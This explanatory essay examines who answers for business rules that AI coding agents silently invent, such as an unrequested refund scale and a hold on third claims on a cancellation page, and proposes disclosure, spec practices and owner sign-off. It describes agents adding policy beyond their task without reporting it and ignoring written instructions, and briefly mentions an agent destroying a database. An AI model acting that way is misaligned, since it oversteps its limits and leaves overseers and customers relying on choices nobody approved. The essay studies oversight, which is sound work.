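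Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations divide responsibility among the leaders who set an agent's goals and limits, the teams that build or configure it, and the people who use it. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an agent makes a payment or permanently deletes data. This fits agents better than the US guidance does, but an invented rule could still go live without approval. Adding a refund condition to a draft page looks harmless and easy to reverse, but the finished page then makes thousands of payments without involving the agent.

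| Regime | Legal force | Who is responsible | Does it reach the 12-month rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Not enforceable | People the bank names for each model | Probably not |
| UK Senior Managers regime | Binding on financial firms | The senior manager for the area | Yes, if the rule leads the firm to break a regulatory requirement |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Voluntary | Leaders, technical teams and users, as the organisation allocates | Perhaps, while the agent is writing it |

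The British approach seems the best suited of the three to invented rules, because it doesn't require anyone to classify the software first. It would be burdensome for a holiday company, but such a company could still borrow the basic idea by writing down which executive is responsible for policy in code.

### Engineer, reviewer, rule owner or executive

No law determines who inside the cottage company answers for the rule, so the company has to decide. It could consider what each person knew about the half refund, whether they had authority over refunds, and whether they could have prevented the rule from reaching customers.

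| Candidate | Knowledge | Authority over refunds | Ability to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who prompted the agent | Little, unless the agent reported the rule | None | Could have asked the agent to list its assumptions |
| Reviewer | May have seen the number | None | Could have refused approval or asked sales |
| Head of sales, the rule owner | None until somebody mentions it | Full, within company policy | Little, without knowing of the rule |
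| Executive in charge of software | None about this rule, but knows how the company uses agents | Depends on the company | Could have required such rules to go to their owners |

Nobody in the table had all three. If the company assigned blame by knowledge alone, it would punish a reviewer who noticed the number and excuse one who never looked. If it assigned blame by authority alone, it would blame the head of sales for a page that nobody had shown them. The engineer and the reviewer are the easiest to blame because their names are on the change, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

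The executive in charge of software is the best candidate to answer for a silent rule. This person decided, or allowed others to decide, that agents would write customer-facing code, and could have arranged for the head of sales to see refund terms. Nobody can know every condition in a company's software, but the executive's job is to make sure that someone with the right authority sees the conditions that matter. If the executive has set up a sensible process and a reviewer ignores it, responsibility shifts towards the reviewer.

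The engineer and the reviewer should answer for failing to raise what they noticed, or would have noticed with ordinary care. Otherwise they would have little reason to read the change. But they should not answer for the choice of 14 days itself. A reviewer who asked sales about the half refund and got no reply has done their job, provided the change did not go ahead anyway.

The head of sales becomes responsible for the rule on learning of it. A head of sales who discovers the refund scale in March and keeps it should be able to defend it in April. The responsibility may start earlier, because a head of sales who knows a cancellation page is about to launch, but hasn't been asked about refunds, ought to wonder what refunds it will give. The head of sales may also be the right person to explain the half refund to customers from the first complaint, even if the executive should face the consequences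 for how it got there.

In a very small company, the founder may prompt the agent, approve the code, set refund terms and run the business. The founder then clearly answers for any rule the agent invents, but nobody else is there to notice it.

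## Disclosure and sign-off for rules written by AI

The executive in charge of software can send refund terms to the head of sales only if a person or tool first reports that the new page contains them. A notice that AI wrote the page would not be enough, because it would not mention the refund terms.

### Three things a disclosure can report

The table shows three notices that the cottage company's agent could put at the top of its pull request.

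| What the notice discloses | Example | What the head of sales can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the code | "A coding agent wrote this change" | Nothing about refunds |
| The code contains a policy choice | "This change sets refund terms that the ticket left open" | Ask what the terms are |
| The choice itself | "Customers who cancel 7 to 13 days ahead get half their money back" | Accept it, change it or reject it |

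A label saying that AI wrote a piece of code can help a reviewer decide how closely to read it, and may help an investigator later. But the same label would appear on a new business rule and on a change to a button's colour. Once agents draft most of a company's code, the label appears nearly everywhere and no longer helps anyone choose what to check.

A notice that the code contains a policy choice is enough to send the change to the right department, but the rule's owner, such as the head of sales, would still need a programmer to explain the code. The owner can decide without that help only if the notice states the choice itself, including every condition the agent added.

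### Asking before the agent writes code

Settling a refund rule takes the least work before any code depends on it. In the SWE-Clar tests, one model's pass rate rose from 6% to 49% when it asked questions first. Spec-driven development is meant to make such questions routine by having developers write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent starts coding.

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, studied what good specifications of this kind contain. (This EPIC is unrelated to the privacy group that commented on Colorado's law.) They scored 114 open-source projects on ten aspects of quality, seven of them from an international standard for software requirements. They derived 40 practices from the best examples.

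Several of the practices would have helped with the cancellation page. One is to write "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" wherever a decision is missing, and a company could stop its agent from coding while any of these markers remain. Another is to give exact limits, such as "a full refund up to 14 days before arrival". A marker works only for a gap that somebody has noticed, so a third practice is to list exceptional cases, which might have prompted somebody to think of promotional bookings.

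Claudino and colleagues also interviewed 15 people who use spec-driven development, and a majority endorsed every practice. One said that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another said their team writes "must" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Their approval is not surprising, because the researchers found them through their own contacts and referrals, and all of them already worked this way.

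The projects with the best specifications spent 11.8% of their commits on bug fixes, compared with 20.4% for those with the worst. This is only a correlation. The better-specified projects also had more contributors (a median of 12.5, against 3), and larger teams may differ in many other ways. The researchers identified bug fixes from the opening words of commit messages, such as "fix", so they would not have counted an invented rule that nobody had questioned. The figures therefore don't measure how many invented rules the practices prevent.

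### Facts to look up and judgments to make

An agent that asks about everything soon becomes a nuisance. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a team at Salesforce whose first version of a workflow sent nearly every open question to a person, including which command ran the tests. Most of the answers were already in the code or its documentation.

The team then separated lookups from judgments. A lookup is a question the agent can answer from evidence, such as whether a component exists. Agents handle these and must cite what they found. People make the judgments, such as what the product should do when a requirement is incomplete, because no evidence contains the answer.

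Pandey's example is a control that lets users of a mobile app design tool disconnect a property from a data field. The agents worked out from the existing code how to detect such a connection and how "undo" should treat it. The team had to decide only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it, and they chose to clear everything. That choice contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow corrected the specification and tests before coding continued. A second piece of work needed no human decision.

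These are two cases from the company that designed the workflow, with no comparison group. The second case may have produced no questions because nothing was left to decide, or because an agent mistook a question that needed judgment for one it could look up.

Such a mistake would be easy to make at the cottage company. The agent can look up where the website stores the arrival date, but deciding whether a customer who cancels ten days ahead deserves a half refund takes judgment. If the agent finds a 14-day limit in an old late-fee calculation, it may cite that limit as the answer about refunds, though the limit was written for late fees. The company could prevent this by letting the agent reuse an existing rule only where the rule's owner has stated that it covers the new case.

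### Listing assumptions and sending them to the owner

The agent will make further choices while it codes, so it also needs to report them afterwards. A list of assumptions in the pull request could begin like this:

- Customers who cancel 7 to 13 days ahead get half their money back. The ticket gave no amount.
- A third refund claim within 12 months goes on hold. The ticket did not mention repeated claims, and no member of staff can release the hold yet.

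Each entry in the agent's list needs to state the condition itself, because merely mentioning a subject added almost nothing in the CTXGAP tests. To catch choices the agent did not identify, a second model could read the finished code without seeing the agent's list and write down every condition that changes what a person pays, receives or qualifies for. Any condition on only one list would deserve a closer look, though the second model would probably raise some false alarms.

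The list then has to reach the head of sales. GitHub lets a project keep a file called CODEOWNERS, which assigns files and folders to people or teams. When a pull request changes one of those files, GitHub automatically requests a review from the assigned owner, and the project can require that owner's approval before the merge.

GitHub's code owners feature assigns reviewers by file location, so a refund limit in a general booking file goes to the booking engineers instead of the sales team. Code owners must also have permission to change the code, which the head of sales wouldn't otherwise need. A company might do better to post the list in the sales team's own task system and hold the merge until somebody there replies.

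### Rules in a decision table

Companies can make routing easier by keeping policy out of ordinary code. A decision table puts each combination of conditions in a row with its result, and the software reads the table when it runs. The Object Management Group, which also publishes the business-rules standard, has a standard for such tables called Decision Model and Notation. The cottage company's refund terms might look like this:

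| Days before arrival | Type of booking | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | Any | Full |
| 7 to 13 | Any | Half |
| Fewer than 7 | Any | None |
| Any | Promotional | None |

The head of sales can read this table without help. A program can also check it for gaps and overlaps, and here it would find an overlap. A promotional booking cancelled 20 days ahead matches both the top row, which gives a full refund, and the bottom row, which gives none. Under the standard, the table's author must either allow only one row to match or specify what happens when several do. In ordinary code, the order of the agent's conditions would have decided the refund, and nobody would have seen the conflict.

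However, the agent could write the refund scale as a decision table and still put the hold on third claims in the payment code. A company that uses decision tables therefore also needs to check for policy outside them.

### What Linux learned from labelling AI code

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, tried both a label for AI help and a human signature, but kept only the signature.

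In early 2026 the project began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line to changes they had made with AI. The line at first named the tool and model. In July, Corbet circulated a proposal in *coding-assistants* (2026) to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), because naming products gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer, a developer who decides which changes to accept, was deleting the lines.

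By October the evidence against the label was stronger. About 10% of the 18,533 commits for version 7.3 carried it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed AI use was much wider. Some contributors did not know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. This made the label unreliable, since a change without it might still involve AI. Nobody knows how many commits should have had the label, so the 10% is not a compliance rate.

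The maintainers had disagreed about the label's purpose. In *Documentation*, a discussion on the kernel's mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman opposed an earlier attempt to drop the label, which he called useful for many changes in his areas. He later supported its removal. Another participant in the discussion asked how much help should trigger the label, since a developer might generate a whole change in one go or review every line of it. Another message described broad agreement that how somebody used an LLM matters more than whether they did.

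Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer includes the label. According to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how contributors made a change but prefer to read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes. The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* already asks for openness in the cover letter and expects contributors to understand everything they submit.

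The signature is a "Signed-off-by" line, which an AI agent must not add. A person who adds it certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code. Under the Linux kernel documentation, that person is also responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and for the contribution as a whole. The signature is easier to enforce than the label because every contribution needs one, whether or not AI wrote the code, so a maintainer can see at once if it is missing.

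But the signature Linux requires would not have revealed the half refund, because it covers an entire change and does not require anyone to state the rules inside it. A developer could honestly sign for the cancellation page without having thought about the 14 days. A less prominent instruction comes closer to what the head of sales needs. An AI assistant that fixes a bug but cannot test the fix must say so explicitly, which gives the maintainer something specific to act on.

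### Senior reviewers at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon held a meeting about a series of outages on its website and app. Press reports that month said junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that the company called the meeting a regular weekly one and said only one of the incidents involved AI. Even in that case, Amazon attributed the damage to systems that let an engineering team's mistake spread too far. Internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

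The dispute affects whether such a rule makes sense. If Amazon is right about the cause, extra checks on AI-assisted changes would miss the same mistake when an engineer makes it without AI. If the original documents were right, review by a senior engineer could well help, because experienced people recognise code that would bring down a database. Nolan quotes an executive at a code review company who describes stopping such a change, which looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems.

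For invented rules, seniority in engineering is the wrong qualification, because it brings no authority over refunds.

### Aviation's rule for added requirements

Aircraft software has a better-targeted procedure in DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Aviation authorities accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. The standard calls a requirement "derived" if developers add it and it either does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement or goes beyond what the higher-level requirements specify.

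Suppose the requirements for an aircraft call for a warning when fuel runs low. Because fuel moves about in the tank, the developers decide that the software will ignore any low reading that lasts less than two seconds, a limit the original requirements don't mention. Under DO-178C the developers must record this new requirement and the reason for it, then pass it to the people responsible for the wider system, including those who assess its safety. Those people must judge whether the delay is harmless, even if the developers are sure it is, because they know what else depends on the warning.

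The cottage company's 14-day limit is effectively a derived requirement. Aviation treats such additions as a normal part of development, so a developer who reports one is not admitting a mistake. The standard applies whether a person or a machine made the addition.

DO-178C requires developers of more critical software to trace source code back to requirements. This can expose an invented rule, because the condition in the code has no requirement behind it. Salesforce's workflow instead links each success criterion to code and a test, which exposes unimplemented requirements but not invented rules.

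An airline passenger's life may depend on this work, and manufacturers spend heavily on it. A holiday company could not trace every line of code, but it could trace the conditions that affect refunds. The standard's assessors look for danger, so a company that copied the procedure would also need somebody who can judge the fairness and cost of its refund rules.

### Whether agents follow an instruction to disclose

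The simplest way to get a list of assumptions is to tell the agent to write one. Many projects keep a context file, a set of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents follow these files. They took instructions from 621 versions of context files in 268 projects, had a model write a program to check compliance with each instruction where possible, and ran the programs on code that agents had committed.

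The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one commit. Average compliance was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Instructions about the development process, the type that most resembles a duty to disclose, averaged 34.0%. That figure comes from only 50 instructions, and the gap with other types was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out instructions with little evidence.

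The measurements are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, so one lapse could change the result a lot. When a researcher inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Some were too strict, and others tended to count a commit as compliant when it contained nothing to check. The programs also examined files, commit messages and branch names, but not the pull request descriptions, where a list of assumptions would normally appear. Voria and colleagues therefore do not provide a disclosure rate. Still, a company that relies only on a written instruction takes a considerable risk that its agent will ignore the instruction every time.

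A DAPLab researcher reached a similar view after using the coding agent Cline, and complained that its rule files "just add text". The agent's clarifying questions also tended to be shallow. One practitioner told Claudino and colleagues that teams actually follow the checks they automate and use to block work. The cottage company could block any pull request that has no list of assumptions. But a program can't tell whether an entry reading "no policy choices" is true, so somebody would have to check a sample.

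None of this evidence shows that any method reduces the number of invented rules that reach customers. Researchers could test this directly by writing 100 tickets with gaps in them, asking rule owners beforehand what each gap should contain, and giving the tickets to agents with and without a given method. They would count the conditions in the finished code that no owner had chosen, and how many of those the agents had reported. Until somebody does this, the case for disclosure rests mainly on reasoning about where rules go unnoticed.

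### How much work the owners would get

Rule owners have other jobs, so the number of changes they receive matters. Suppose a company makes 200 code changes a week, 30 of which contain policy, and an owner takes ten minutes to consider each one.

A filter, such as a model that reads every change, catches 24 of the 30 policy changes (80%) and wrongly flags 17 of the other 170 (10%), so owners receive 41 changes a week.

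| Approach | Changes sent to owners | Owners' time per week | Policy changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 200 | 33.3 hours | None, if owners notice every rule |
| Filter that catches 80% and wrongly flags 10% | 41 | 6.8 hours | 6 |
| Filter that catches 95% and wrongly flags 30% | About 80 | 13.3 hours | 1 or 2 |

Five owners sharing the 6.8 hours would each spend about 80 minutes a week on this, which seems bearable. But six missed changes a week is about 300 a year. The more sensitive filter would catch most of them, but would take about 86 minutes of owners' time for each additional policy change it caught. That isn't worth the time for a discount on firewood but probably is for a rule that refuses loans, so a company could set the filter differently for different parts of its software.

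The company would not know how many policy changes its filter missed unless it checked some of the changes the filter did not flag. With the 80% filter, checking 16 of the 159 unflagged changes each week would take another 2.7 hours and find a missed policy change about every 12 days. After a few months, the company would have a fair estimate of how well the filter works.

### A minimal sign-off rule

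A company could adopt a rule short enough to fit on one page.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A change adds, alters or removes a condition that affects what people outside the software team pay, receive or qualify for, and no policy in force already states the result |
| Content | The condition in a plain sentence, an example on each side of every limit, what the request said about it, and whom it affects |
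| Signer | The rule owner, or a deputy whom the owner has named in writing; the signature covers the rule and not the code |
| Exceptions | Tests without real customers; urgent fixes, for up to five working days, if the company can reverse their effects |
| Expiry | When the condition changes, when the policy behind it changes, or after 12 months |

The trigger includes removals because a rewrite can drop a rule without anyone noticing. It leaves out changes that correctly apply a stated policy because programmers can check those themselves.

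An example such as "A customer who paid €400 gets €400 back at 14 days and €200 at 13" is harder to misread than a general description. The company can also run the examples against the code before release to catch any mismatch, such as the head of sales signing for a half refund when the code pays 40%.

At the cottage company, the head of sales would receive one page listing five conditions, and might accept four but reject the hold on third claims. The developer would remove the hold and release the rest. The signed page would then supply the "Decision" entry in the company's record of the rule.

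When a sign-off expires, the rule should keep running, because switching it off would leave customers with no refunds at all. The owner would receive a reminder, and the executive in charge of software would take over if nobody answered within 30 days. For a public body, a signature may not be enough, since an official cannot bring a rule into force just by signing it if the rule needs notice and comment.

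### Rubber-stamping and delay

The head of sales may approve 41 changes a week as mechanically as programmers approve code. One practitioner in the study by Claudino and colleagues doubted that anybody would read everything agents produce. The risk grows with the number of false alarms, because a head of sales who finds that 17 of 41 requests contain no policy will soon start to skim.

The company could hide the agent's choice and ask the head of sales a question such as "What should a customer get back for cancelling ten days ahead?" The head of sales then has to think about the rule, and an answer that doesn't match the code shows that the rule needs discussion. This takes longer than clicking "accept", so it suits the few rules that affect many people or large sums. If the company gives an owner 41 rules to sign in half an hour, the signature mainly moves the blame to the sales department.

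The complaint that sign-off causes delay is fairer, because an agent can write the cancellation page in 13 minutes and the head of sales may be away for a week. The company could still release the page and, until the head of sales returns, have staff decide each refund or give everyone a full refund. If 20 customers cancelled that week and each received €400 instead of the €200 the unsigned rule would have given them, full refunds would cost an extra €4,000. The company can compare that with the cost of launching a week late. Both temporary options treat customers at least as well as the unsigned rule would, provided the staff are fair.

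### Stigma, and equal rules for human programmers

Labels can also make people treat AI-written code as inferior regardless of its quality. In a discussion among developers of the Haskell programming language, Moritz (2026) asked whether a contributor who met every requirement on disclosure, understanding and quality was still using a workflow that the project did not fully accept. Some kernel developers openly wanted labels to have this effect. *Documentation* mentions that disclosing LLM use helps maintainers give such patches lower priority. Contributors who expect that treatment have a good reason to leave the label off.

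Project maintainers with little time may be entitled to set such priorities. A company that wants to find invented rules doesn't need to set them, because a plain statement of the refund terms works just as well without naming its author, so the draft rule does not mention AI.

Applying the same requirement to rules written by people also answers the charge of double standards. Linuxiac reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejects rules against using particular tools and thinks developers should understand their code whichever tools they use. Human programmers wrote Colorado's 900 incorrect benefits rules. A requirement limited to AI would also invite arguments about who wrote a rule whenever a developer had edited an agent's draft.

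There is still a case for starting with agents, because they produce far more changes and can list their assumptions in seconds, whereas a programmer might take fifteen minutes and resent the form. A company could reasonably require the full list from every agent and accept a sentence or two from a person who has already spoken to the head of sales. The head of sales should sign in both cases, because the refund rule is the same.
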